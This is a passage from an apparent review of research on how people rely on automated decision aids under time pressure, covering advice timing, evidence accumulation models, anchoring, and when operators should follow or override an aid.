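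The researchers suggest that a tendency to overrely may be a personal trait, but they found no significant relationship between overreliance and questionnaire measures of personality, enjoyment of hard thinking or performance under time pressure. They also report that people who overrelied more were faster. However, the correlations they print are −0.04 and −0.02, far too small to be significant in groups of about 136 people, so at least some of the figures must be wrong or mislabelled.

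Differences in skill could explain much of the split. Everyone was new to the task, but some people are better at logic puzzles than others, and a person who can find the best medicine unaided will more often notice when the aid recommends a worse one. If so, someone who overrelies on the aid in one task may not do so in a task they are good at.

The order of advice may matter more for people who overrely. Some participants in the second experiment got a random mix of puzzles with no advice, advice first or advice second. Among these participants, those who overrelied more scored 55 per cent on hard puzzles under the timer when the advice came first and 70 per cent when it came second. The others were about equally accurate in both orders and faster with the advice first. This analysis was exploratory and covered only part of the sample, but it is one reason for interest in interfaces that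 adapt to the operator.

Without the timer, people who saw advice first on only some puzzles overrelied on it more than people who saw it first on every puzzle. Under the timer, this difference disappeared, perhaps because people were already overrelying more.

### Experts who have already answered

Advice-second helps only if people are willing to change their answers. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found that trained professionals hardly ever changed theirs. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each, with no deadline. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight recorded their own reading first, then saw the results and could revise it.

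The eight radiologists who read the image first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They revised only about 5 per cent even of the answers that disagreed with the AI. Their final answers were therefore close to what they would have given without AI, so comparing the two groups gives a rough idea of how much early advice influences a radiologist.

Radiologists who saw the AI's results immediately reported modestly more of the findings it flagged, 71 per cent compared with 65 per cent for the other group. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60 per cent. The effect was clearest near this cut-off, where findings just above and just below should look much alike.

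| | AI confidence 55–59%, no flag | AI confidence 60–65%, flag |
|---|---|---|
| Advice-first radiologists reported | 20% | 48% |
| Advice-second radiologists reported | 25% | 40% |

The advice-second group also reported more of the findings just above the line, so those findings were evidently somewhat easier to see. But the jump was 28 points in the advice-first group and 15 in the advice-second group, so the flag itself seems to have influenced people who saw it from the start.

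That influence did not always help. On findings about which radiologists usually agree, when the AI was right, the advice-first group was right 96 per cent of the time and the advice-second group 94 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the advice-first group was right 62 per cent of the time and the advice-second group 66 per cent. With so few radiologists, these gaps could be due to chance, but they are in the direction we would expect if early advice makes people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it is right.

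Both groups were less accurate overall (91 and 90 per cent) than the AI alone (94 per cent). These figures make performance look better than it was, because only about 7 per cent of the possible findings were present, and a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93 per cent.

Early advice swayed radiologists mainly on less urgent findings. The advice-first group reported 76 per cent of the non-critical findings that the AI flagged, against 65 per cent for the advice-second group. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into diagnosing the critical ones. They compared critical and non-critical findings only after seeing their main results, so the difference needs confirming.

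Early advice also made some radiologists more careful. When they saw a finding that the AI had not flagged, those in the advice-first group wanted a colleague's opinion 11 per cent of the time, against 6 per cent in the advice-second group. The advice-first group also found the AI useful on 36 per cent of images, against 17 per cent in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues think that reopening a finished reading takes effort, which would make late advice easy to disregard.

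Mastrianni and colleagues found that experts can still benefit from late advice. They gave 35 clinicians from six health systems limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians handled some cases without AI support, some with a simulated AI's summary of the patient's information, and some with the summary plus a recommendation that appeared at the end.

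Many clinicians had made an initial decision by the time the recommendation arrived, and some used it to check their thinking. Clinicians decided correctly more often with the summary and recommendation than with no AI support, even though the recommendations were sometimes wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve accuracy, but accuracy with it was not significantly different from accuracy with both. Neither kind of support slowed decisions.

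In a real emergency, it would be harder to say when advice comes "second", after clinicians have formed their own view, because information about the patient keeps arriving and changing and they revise their views continuously. A recommendation shown early may be based on too little information, but if it is delayed until more is available, the team may already have acted.

### What the order costs and what it protects

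Asking people for an answer before showing them the advice can slow them down a lot when they are in a hurry. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people under time pressure took 55 seconds per puzzle when the advice came after their first answer and 41 seconds when it came before. Those who got no advice took 44 seconds under the same pressure, which suggests that considering the advice after answering added about 11 seconds.

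At those average speeds, a person could treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with the advice first and 22 with it second. Multiplying by the average scores gives about 22 points for advice-first and 17 for advice-second. The advice-first worker would fall about eight points short of a perfect score, compared with five for the advice-second worker. Showing the advice first therefore leads to more right treatments and more wrong ones. The better order depends on what happens to the patients who are still waiting.

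Without time pressure, it is less clear that showing the advice second makes the task take longer. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, untimed puzzles took 65 seconds with the advice second and 48 with it first, but there was almost no difference in their second experiment. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both orders. But the fastest averaged just over a minute and the slowest more than six, so a study of 19 people could easily have missed a real difference. When asked whether the AI had made them faster, the radiologists who saw the advice second gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for those who saw it first.

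A similar trade-off appears in longer tasks. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either enough time or too little for a task that involved reasoning from documents. Participants could use a chatbot early on, only later, throughout or not at all. Early access improved critical thinking when time was short but could impair it when there was enough time. Zhi and Lee (2026), summarizing this work in *Combining Structured Tasks and Behavioral Logs for Measuring AI's Impact on Cognition*, explain that people with early access consulted the chatbot before studying the documents closely and then reasoned within its framing, while people with late access had already engaged with the material themselves.

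Showing the advice second takes longer, but it lets the operator form a judgement that the aid has not influenced, and it lets the aid correct a hurried look. That correction is possible only if the operator has enough time left to act on the advice. If an officer has ten seconds per traveller and takes nine of them to reach an answer, a disagreement that appears in the last second will probably change nothing. With a reliable aid, it may be better to shorten the first look than the final decision, since Rieger and Manzey found that late advice could make up for a shorter inspection. But a shorter look would leave the officer less able to notice when an unreliable aid is wrong.

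## How does advice enter a hurried decision?

Switch rates and accuracy show what people decided, but not how the advice influenced them. One hurried officer might answer "same" only because that word was on the screen. Another might notice a difference between the faces, doubt it because of the advice, and also answer "same". If the aid got worse, the first officer would make more mistakes than the second. Psychologists try to distinguish such cases with evidence accumulation models, which use response times as well as answers.

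### A race between two answers

The linear ballistic accumulator, the model that researchers have fitted most fully to automated advice, treats a choice as a race. Each possible answer has its own running total of evidence. The total begins at a starting point *a* and grows at a steady rate *v*, and the person gives whichever answer first reaches a threshold *b*. The time an answer takes is

time = (b − a) / v + constant

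where the constant covers taking in the display and pressing the key.

The rate reflects how strongly the case supports an answer, so clear photographs raise the rate for the right one. The threshold reflects caution, and the starting point reflects any leaning the person has before looking. Starting points and rates also vary randomly from one decision to the next, so a person can judge the same pair of faces differently on two occasions. People who are short of time lower their threshold. They answer sooner, but on less evidence, so random variation leads them to the wrong answer more often.

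An example with invented numbers, and no randomness or constant, shows how advice could matter more in a hurry. Evidence for the right answer starts at 0 and grows by 1.0 per second. Wrong advice gives the wrong answer a head start of 0.3, but its evidence grows by only 0.8 per second because the case supports it less well. At a threshold of 2, the right answer takes 2.0 seconds and the wrong one 2.1, so the person chooses correctly. If hurry lowers the threshold to 1, the person chooses the wrong answer, which gets there in 0.88 seconds while the right one takes 1.0. The right answer needs 1.5 seconds to make up the head start, and the hurried person decides before then.

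The result depends on the advice acting as a head start. Suppose the advice instead raises the wrong answer's rate from 0.8 to 0.9, with no head start. The right answer then wins at every threshold, but if the rate rose to 1.1, the wrong answer would. Knowing which part of the race the advice changes therefore helps determine whether hurrying makes people more open to advice.

### Advice that slows the other answer

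Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) fitted this model to a simulated air traffic control task in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*. Their 24 participants, psychology students and other volunteers in Western Australia, watched two aircraft approach a crossing point and judged whether they would come too close. Each person made 2,400 decisions over two days, half of them with an aid that was right nine times in ten. The aid's recommendation appeared next to the aircraft from the start, and participants had eight seconds to answer.

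| | Right answers, aided | Right answers, unaided | Time for a right answer, aided | Time for a right answer, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Aid wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

(The unaided columns come from closely matched pairs of aircraft.)

Since the aid was right on 90 per cent of trials, these figures imply that participants scored about 92 per cent with it, slightly better than either they or the aid scored alone. They did not answer faster when the aid was right. When it was wrong, those who still answered correctly took almost half a second longer.

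In the model, a recommendation can add to the evidence for the recommended answer (excitation) or slow the accumulation of evidence for the other answer (inhibition). Strickland and colleagues found some excitation but far more inhibition. In their simulations, inhibition accounted for most of the aid's benefits and harms.

The illustration shows why inhibition fits the times in the table. With rates of 1.0 and 0.8, a threshold of 2 and no head start, the right answer takes 2.0 seconds and the wrong one 2.5. If right advice lowers the wrong answer's rate by 0.15, the wrong answer takes 3.1 seconds. The right answer still takes 2.0 seconds, but random variation is less likely to make the wrong one finish first. If wrong advice lowers the right answer's rate by 0.15, the right answer takes 2.35 seconds, only 0.15 seconds less than the wrong one.

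Inhibition also gives some protection against blind agreement. Slowing one answer can't carry the other to its threshold, so the person still has to take in some evidence from the aircraft. Excitation could in principle produce an answer from the advice alone. Strickland and colleagues found that people with more inhibition gained more accuracy from the aid, and people with more excitation lost more when it was wrong. But the protection was partial, since participants who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice, with a correlation of 0.79.

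Several features of the experiment encouraged people to check the advice. The aid was only about as accurate as they were, and accepting wrong advice cost them nine times as much of their bonus as any other mistake. They did not know the exact penalty, but the instructions warned them that it was much larger. There was also little time pressure, because people had eight seconds to answer and usually took about two. The experiment therefore shows how advice can work when people have enough time, but not whether a tight deadline would change this.

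A study using a different method gives some support to the idea that wrong advice slows decisions. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 36 university students in Taiwan, 32 of whom were included in the analysis, had two seconds to classify each shape as a circle or an ellipse. They worked with an aid that was right 82 per cent of the time in one session, with one that was right 50 per cent of the time in another, and without an aid in a third. Right advice generally did not make them more efficient, by a measure that compares the full spread of response times with and without help, but wrong advice slowed them down. They also took longer with the 50 per cent aid than with none, although its advice was no better than chance.

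Strickland and colleagues conclude that an imperfect aid may slow operators down when they have the least time to spare. If a controller has two and a half seconds to respond and wrong advice delays the right answer by half a second, some right answers will come too late.

### Better aids and direct influence

An aid that is much better than its operator seems to influence decisions more directly. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with the same kind of task, compared aids that were 75 and 95 per cent reliable. Participants built up evidence directly from the recommendations of the stronger aid but not the weaker one, which they mainly treated as an adviser. The stronger aid also had larger effects on their answers and response times, and they reported trusting it more.

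People who accumulated more evidence directly from the advice also tended to report more trust. The 2021 experiment found no significant link between trust and its measures of how much the aid helped or hurt, but a sample of 24 could easily miss one. The later result suggests that trust may lead people to rely on an aid by making them count its recommendation as evidence.

When advice influences the decision directly, an operator can answer without examining the case, and a lower threshold makes this easier. Suppose an operator has taken in nothing about the case, and the advice alone adds 0.4 per second to the recommended answer. That answer would reach a threshold of 2 after 5 seconds, or 1 after 2.5 seconds. These numbers are again invented, but they suggest why a highly reliable aid and a short deadline could together lead people to stop checking.

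Direct influence also depends on what else the operator has to do. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which people judged aircraft conflicts and, in some blocks, also had to respond differently to aircraft with certain call signs. Excitation was larger when participants had no call signs to watch for. Holding it back when they did makes sense, because a quick answer prompted by the aid would leave less time to notice the call sign. However, the estimates of excitation did not clearly differ from zero in either condition, so the evidence is stronger for a difference between the conditions than for excitation in either one.

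Averages can also hide considerable differences in how people use an aid. Mahoney and Houpt (2019), in *Effects of Decision Type and Aid Accuracy on User Performance*, analysed data from 44 students who sorted short bars from long ones in a simulated quality check. The aid was right on either 80 or 95 per cent of trials. In some blocks the students chose "short" or "long" themselves, and in others they pressed a key to agree or disagree with the aid.

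When students had to agree or disagree with the 95 per cent aid, some agreed very quickly whatever it recommended. Others took about as long as when they chose the answer themselves. The typical response took 0.66 seconds with this aid and about 0.8 seconds with the weaker one. In the fitted model, the difference came from both a lower threshold and faster accumulation of evidence with the better aid. But Mahoney and Houpt fitted the model to all the students' responses as if they came from one person, so the low threshold may come mostly from the students who agreed very quickly.

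Where advice comes from can change how cautious people are. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people looked for bone fractures in X-rays, with advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or a human. Participants took longer over the algorithm's advice because, according to the model, their threshold was higher. Their rates and starting preferences did not differ between the two sources. The extra caution remained when the human advisers were described as expert radiologists. Time pressure should reduce this caution, since it gives people a reason to lower the same threshold.

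### How much people look before they answer

Strickland and colleagues' participants could see both aircraft at once, but a baggage screener has to search for the evidence. A screener who stops searching early may have accepted the aid's answer or run out of time. Recording where people look gives a more direct measure of how much they checked.

In the baggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, the aid's recommendation appeared two seconds before the X-ray image. Participants then saw the whole bag for a fifth of a second before searching it through the movable window. They uncovered 27 per cent of the image when the bag held a weapon, since they could stop once they found it, and 47 per cent when it didn't.

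Both the aid and time pressure shortened the search of harmless bags. People uncovered more of these bags than of bags that held a weapon, but the gap fell from 22.7 percentage points with a ten-second limit to 16.8 with a five-second limit. It also fell from 22.0 points without the aid to 18.0 with it. One participant never uncovered any part of a harmless bag while the aid was available.

Hurried participants moved the window faster as well, covering about 15 per cent of the image per second instead of 11, but this did not make up for the lost time. Their accuracy fell by 9.4 points on bags with a weapon and by 4.0 points on harmless ones, so most of the added mistakes were missed weapons.

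Searching less because of the aid was not necessarily a mistake. Half of all bags held a weapon, but in each block of 60, the aid cleared 23 bags and only one of them held a weapon. A participant who had learned this pattern had good reason to stop searching sooner after an all-clear, although doing so made it harder to find the one weapon the aid had missed.

The experiment also shows that expectations can matter more when people are hurried. Seventy per cent of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With five seconds, participants were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere. With ten seconds, there was no difference. People may have searched the likely quarter first and run out of time before they reached the others. The result also seems to fit a head start that counts for more when people stop early, but the search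 explanation is simpler.

*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2024) used the same uncovering method with a more reliable aid. Participants searched for target letters in a simulated medical image, and the researchers varied time pressure from trial to trial in one experiment and from block to block in another. People again searched less when they were hurried and when they had the aid. Time pressure made them worse at telling images with a target from images without one, but only when they worked without the aid.

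Rieger and Manzey conclude that participants followed the aid without checking it thoroughly. That is plausible, but participants with the aid did worse than the aid alone, with or without strong time pressure, so they must have overridden some of its right answers. A person who checks only a third of an image may miss a real target or mistake a harmless shape for one.

Why people stopped searching can't be inferred from how much they searched. In the accumulation model, a hurried person searches less because the threshold is lower. A person with a trusted aid may search less with the threshold unchanged, because the advice has already supplied part of the evidence. Both would uncover the same area of the image, but only the first would decide on less evidence in total.

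Eye tracking can show how people check AI advice in tasks where they look freely. In *RelEYEance*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded people's gaze during a monitoring task with AI-suggested alarms, similar to supervising drones. People's gaze patterns while they verified alarms distinguished appropriate reliance from overreliance and underreliance, and were related to their performance. In a second study, a model based on these patterns could detect overreliance and underreliance while people were working.

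Wu and colleagues use these terms differently from most of the research described so far. They judge reliance by whether a person suitably balances answering fast against verifying the alarm, as well as by whether the final answer is right. Suppose two drone operators accept the same correct alarm after three seconds. One looked at the drone first and the other looked only at the alarm. An accumulation model fitted to that one decision could not tell them apart, because their answers and times are identical, but their eye movements would differ.

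### Anchoring

Anchoring may also explain why advice has more influence in a hurry. On this account, a person starts from the aid's answer and adjusts away from it, but stops too soon. With less time, they adjust less and end up closer to the advice. Mastrianni and colleagues used a version of this idea to reconcile two experiments that seemed to conflict, as described earlier.

The idea suits numerical estimates best, because people have a number to adjust from and the weight of advice measures how far they move. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists gave AI estimates more weight under time pressure, which is consistent with the idea. In a choice between two answers, the closest equivalent is a head start for the answer the aid recommends, which is how *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) describes the effect of AI advice. It argues that advice which arrives too smoothly shifts the starting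 point so far that users need little evidence of their own before they decide, and that confronting them with a contradiction would move it back. This proposed model still needs testing against the alternatives.

Strickland and colleagues tested something close to anchoring. A reviewer had suggested that people might process the advice before looking at the aircraft, which would produce a single jump in evidence at the start. In the model, such a jump is equivalent to lowering the threshold for the recommended answer by the same amount, so the researchers let the thresholds depend on the recommendation. They found no support for the reviewer's suggestion.

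The simple race, without randomness, shows how the accounts differ:

| | Head start for the recommended answer | Excitation | Inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the advice is right | sooner | sooner | no sooner |
| Right answers when the advice is wrong | no later | no later | later |
| Influence of advice on who wins as the threshold falls | grows | does not change | does not change |

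The response times in the 2021 experiment match the inhibition column. With random variation, the accounts differ only in degree on the last row, because a hurried person has more close races and even a small change in rate can change the winner.

Anchoring could still explain decisions made under other conditions. Participants in the 2021 experiment saw the advice and the aircraft together, had plenty of time and faced a heavy penalty for blind agreement. An aid that gives its answer before the case appears, as in the baggage experiment, is more likely to anchor the operator's judgment.

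Response times alone would not rule out a version of anchoring in which wrong advice makes people demand more evidence for the other answer, because this would delay right answers just as inhibition does. Varying the deadline would help to separate the two explanations. In the earlier illustration, inhibition delayed the right answer by 0.35 seconds at a threshold of 2, and it would delay it by 0.18 seconds at a threshold of 1. Demanding an extra 0.35 of evidence would add 0.35 seconds at both thresholds.

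Such an experiment would be more convincing than finding which model best fits existing data. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of 28 publications that apply accumulation models to road users, warns that when researchers estimate starting points, rates and thresholds, they can mistake a change in one for a change in another. The review adds that if a model fits better when its starting point is free to vary, this does not by itself show that people were leaning towards an answer beforehand.

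Researchers could also show the same advice early on some trials and late on others, keeping the total time to study each case the same. If advice causes a single jump, it should have its full effect at once, even with one second left. If it changes the rate, its effect should build up over the remaining time. Cao and colleagues found that less decision time reduced reliance, which fits a change in rate better. Rastogi and colleagues found that hurried people accepted more planted errors, which fits a single jump better. But both results have the simpler explanations given earlier, so varying when the advice appears would be a cleaner test.

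## When is it right to follow the aid because time is short?

Following an aid's advice in a hurried decision makes sense only if the aid is more likely to be right than the operator would be in the time available. An operator who is right to override an aid when there is plenty of time may therefore be right to follow it in a rush.

### The rule for disagreements

Suppose a case has two possible answers. The aid is right with probability p, the operator is right with probability h, and their errors are unrelated. The advice matters only when they disagree, and then exactly one of them is right. The aid alone is right in p(1 − h) of all cases and the operator alone in (1 − p)h, so the chance that the aid is right in a disagreement is

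p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h]

This exceeds one half when p(1 − h) > (1 − p)h, which simplifies to p > h. An operator who knows nothing else about the case should follow whichever of the two is more accurate.

| | Aid | Operator | Only the aid is right | Only the operator is right | Aid right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample time | 70% | 90% | 7% | 27% | 21% |
| In a hurry | 70% | 65% | 24.5% | 19.5% | 56% |
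| Face-matching averages | 92.3% | 65.3% | 32% | 5% | 86% |

This operator should override the aid when there is ample time but follow it in a hurry, so relying on it more under time pressure is correct. Sticking to one's own answers in a hurry lowers accuracy by five points (from 70 to 65 per cent), while following the aid when there is ample time lowers it by 20. A habit of following the aid that continues after the time pressure ends could therefore do more harm than the time pressure did.

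The last row uses the averages from the experiment by Hua and colleagues. The aid was so much better than the participants that they should have followed it almost every time, whether or not time was short. By the same formula, the aid would be right in 85 per cent of disagreements after ten seconds of viewing and 88 per cent after two. Even when participants called their first answer definite, the aid would be right in about 81 per cent of disagreements.

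The choice was closer in the baggage experiment by Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey. Participants were about five points more accurate than the aid when they had ten seconds and about one point less accurate when they had five. The comparison is rough because these averages include trials with the aid, but it suggests that people had reason to prefer their own judgement at ten seconds and the aid's at five. Always following the aid at five seconds would have improved their accuracy only slightly, so it mattered little that they did not shift towards it.

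### Shared errors

The aid and the operator usually make related errors, since a blurred photograph is hard for both. This does not change the cut-off. If both are right in a share b of cases, the aid alone is right in p − b and the operator alone in h − b, so the aid is still more likely to be right in a disagreement whenever p is greater than h. But related errors do change how often it is right in disagreements. Hua and colleagues gave their aid its errors on relatively difficult pairs, and judging from their counts, it appears to have been right in roughly 90 per cent of disagreements, rather than 86.

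Agreement between the operator and the aid is less reliable when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose each is right on 90 of 100 cases. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82 cases and are both wrong on one. If they share half of their errors, they agree on 90 and are both wrong on five. The chance that an agreed answer is wrong rises from about 1 per cent to almost 6, and a hurried operator is unlikely to recheck it.

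*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who mistakes agreement based on shared evidence for independent confirmation. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, show that such a person can become less accurate with an AI than without one, because they count the shared evidence twice. If the person gives the AI's evidence full weight and already has more than half of it, a more capable AI can make them even less accurate.

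### Knowing something the aid does not

Following the better judge on average also wastes whatever the operator knows about the particular case. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives an idea of how much this can be worth. On questions about AI safety, the majority or most common answer of three human raters was right 62.5 per cent of the time and an AI model was right 65.3 per cent. Always following the model would therefore gain less than three points over the humans. Someone who could always tell which of the two was right would score 78 to 79 per cent. (With unrelated errors, the figure would have been about 87.)

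Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use the term "broken leg" for cases in which a person correctly spots an algorithm's error. The term comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema, and an observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg. Such knowledge can be quick to use. An officer who knows that a traveller's identical twin is in the same queue can discount a face-matching aid in a second.

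People may stop looking for these cases. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the algorithm could discourage people from correcting it.

One refinement is to compare the person's and the AI's chances of being right on each case. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tested this with 293 people. Designs based on both chances led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone.

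But following whichever is more confident, the operator or the aid, can give worse results than following either one alone, even when each one's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose an aid gives every answer with 60 per cent confidence, while an operator is 70 per cent confident on half of the cases and 50 per cent confident on the rest. Each is right 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the aid is right on all of the cases in the first half and on only 20 per cent of those in the second. Following the more confident one means using the operator's answers on the first half, where 70 per cent are right, and the aid's on the second, where 20 per cent are right. Overall accuracy is then 45 per cent.

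Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for combining two judges' probabilities will sometimes do worse than the less accurate judge, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. Their result leaves room for one safer arrangement, in which one judge corrects only the other's obvious errors. For hurried operators whose aid is more accurate than they are, that means following the aid unless it is plainly wrong.

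### Weak spots and unequal costs

Average reliability can also mislead. The earlier face-matching aid was right on 78 of 80 pairs with recent photographs but only 12 of 20 with old ones. An officer who is right on 75 per cent of both kinds would judge 90 of the 100 pairs correctly by always following the aid, and 93 by following it only on recent photographs. If haste cuts the officer's accuracy to 55 per cent, always following the aid is best. Deciding when to follow the aid therefore requires knowing how reliable it is on each kind of case, which is hard to establish for rare ones.

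The rule also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose half of all bags hold a weapon, and a screener and an aid have the accuracies from the face-matching experiment. If the screener suspects a weapon but the aid clears the bag, the chance of a weapon is about 14 per cent. If missing a weapon is nine times as bad as a needless search, searching is worthwhile whenever that chance exceeds 10 per cent, so the screener should override the aid even though it is probably right.

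Real weapons are much rarer, which weakens the case for searching. If one bag in 100 holds a weapon and both accuracies stay the same, the chance of a weapon in this disagreement falls to about one in 630. Searching is then worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 630 times as bad as a needless search, as missing a bomb on an aircraft may well be.

### The price of time

Operators may also be right to follow an aid when other cases are waiting, even if they could do better by thinking longer. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure scored 0.72 in 39 seconds per puzzle when the advice came first, and 0.75 in 56 seconds when it came second. Their second experiment showed the same trade-off.

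| In 20 minutes | Cases | Points earned | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-first | 31 | 22 | 8.6 |
| Advice-second | 21 | 16 | 5.4 |

The faster order is better unless a lost point does roughly twice as much harm as an earned point does good (1.9 times on these figures, 2.1 times on the second experiment's). This assumes that another patient is always waiting and that leaving one untreated does no harm beyond the missed points. If only 21 patients arrive in the 20 minutes, people using the slower order can treat them all and get more right.

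The aid alone scored 0.70, so participants' own work added little in either order. Working for 39 seconds with the advice first gained 0.02 points per case over accepting every recommendation unread. The slower order took another 17 seconds and gained another 0.03. Both gains are about the size of the uncertainty in the averages. Whether they are worth the time depends on how much harm a mistake does, and a mistaken prescription for a real patient could easily do more than twice as much harm as a correct one does good.

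### Why people with an aid often score below the aid alone

Operators lose a correct answer when they override right advice and gain one when they override wrong advice, so they beat their aid only if more than half of their overrides are correct. This is difficult when the aid is much better than they are.

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three experiments in which 113 adults judged, with no time limit, whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. A simulated aid gave its answer just before each image, and participants knew that it was right 93 per cent of the time. Participants were right on about 84 per cent of images alone and 90 per cent with the aid, so they would have done better by always copying its answers.

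Bartlett and McCarley compared participants' sensitivity (d′) with the sensitivity that seven ways of using the aid would have produced:

| How the operator uses the aid | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Averages both sets of evidence, giving the better judge more weight | +1.00 |
| Averages both sets of evidence equally | +0.92 |
| Requires less evidence for the aid's answer, by the ideal amount | +0.69 |
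| Answers "orange" if either judge does | +0.46 |
| Leaves every decision to the better judge | +0.29 |
| Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements, chosen at random | +0.11 |
| Tosses a coin in every disagreement | −0.27 |

Participants did better than they would have by tossing a coin, but worse than if they had left every decision to the aid. Averaging the evidence is possible only if the aid reports how strong its evidence is. It did so in two of the three experiments, but participants did no better in those than in the third, where the aid gave only its answer.

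The third row of the table applies the rule for disagreements to each image separately. When an aid is right 93 per cent of the time, the odds that it is right are about 13 to 1, so people should override it only when their own evidence for the other colour is stronger than that. Participants shifted in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. They behaved as if the odds were about 3.5 to 1, as they would be for an aid that was right less than 80 per cent of the time. A different account fits the results almost as well, in which each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements and that share varies widely between people. Bartlett and McCarley consider the first account more plausible.

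People use aids less efficiently in more realistic tasks. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), people searched X-rays for knives with a 93 per cent reliable aid, and their performance was closest to the coin-tossing model. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed five face-matching experiments in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) and again found performance closest to the least efficient models.

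The results of Hua and colleagues fit the same pattern. Tossing a coin in every disagreement gives an accuracy halfway between the operator's and the aid's:

| Viewing time | Halfway between person and aid | Actual final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| 5 seconds | 78.9% | 79.3% |
| 10 seconds | 80.0% | 79.8% |

Participants switched much more often when they had been guessing, so their choices were not random. But on average they gained no more from the aid than if they had flipped a coin to decide whether to switch. This held after both two seconds and ten, so hurrying did not correct their underreliance.

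Underreliance also appears when people use chatbots without a deadline. Kong and colleagues analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the ideal weight. Giving it the ideal weight would have raised accuracy by about 2.6 more points with GPT-4o and by almost nothing with the weaker model.

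### Do aids below 70 per cent reliability do harm?

According to a well-known rule of thumb, an aid less than about 70 per cent reliable is worse than no aid. The rule comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, who scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether people did significantly better or worse with automation than without it. A line fitted to these scores crossed from harm to benefit at 70 per cent reliability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 63 to 77 per cent.

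Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They estimated the crossover at 65 per cent from 34 comparisons in 12 studies, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent.

The evidence of harm is also narrow. Only two of the 12 studies found that people did worse with the aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar drone flight simulations. Without them, there would be no crossover to estimate. In both, the aid supported a secondary task that people did alongside a more important one. Aids that were 64 to 67 per cent reliable had effects ranging from moderate harm in these simulations to very large benefits in a visual search task.

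A single accuracy threshold for following the aid is implausible, because the benefit depends on how the aid compares with the person using it. Following an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time can help an operator who is right 65 per cent of the time and harm one who is right 90 per cent of the time. The better operator can avoid the harm by ignoring the aid, and may benefit from following it only when unsure.

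People's reluctance to follow aids gives them some protection from bad ones. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) tested aids that were 60, 85 and 96 per cent reliable. Only the two more reliable aids improved performance. But people came closest to making the best possible use of the 60 per cent aid and fell furthest short with the most reliable ones. This is because an aid that is only 60 per cent reliable should be given little weight.

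Time pressure may weaken that protection, as it seems to have done in Rice and colleagues' drone experiments. An organisation considering an aid should therefore measure how accurate its operators are without one at the speed they actually work, and compare the aid with that figure instead of 70 per cent.

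## When do operators override the AI, and are they right to?

Even an aid that is more accurate than its operators is sometimes wrong, and ideally they would override it only then. In a task with two possible answers, an override either corrects one of the aid's errors or discards good advice. (With more than two answers, an operator can also replace one wrong answer with another.)

An override rate does not show how many of the overrides were right. Suppose two border officers each check 1,000 travellers with an aid that judges 950 of them correctly, and each officer overrides it 60 times. Both have an override rate of 6%, even if one officer corrects most of the aid's 50 errors and the other corrects none.

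| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 40 | 10 |
| Good advice discarded | 20 | 50 |
| Final answers that are right | 970 | 910 |

Both officers override 6 per cent of the advice, but the first does better than the aid alone and the second does worse.

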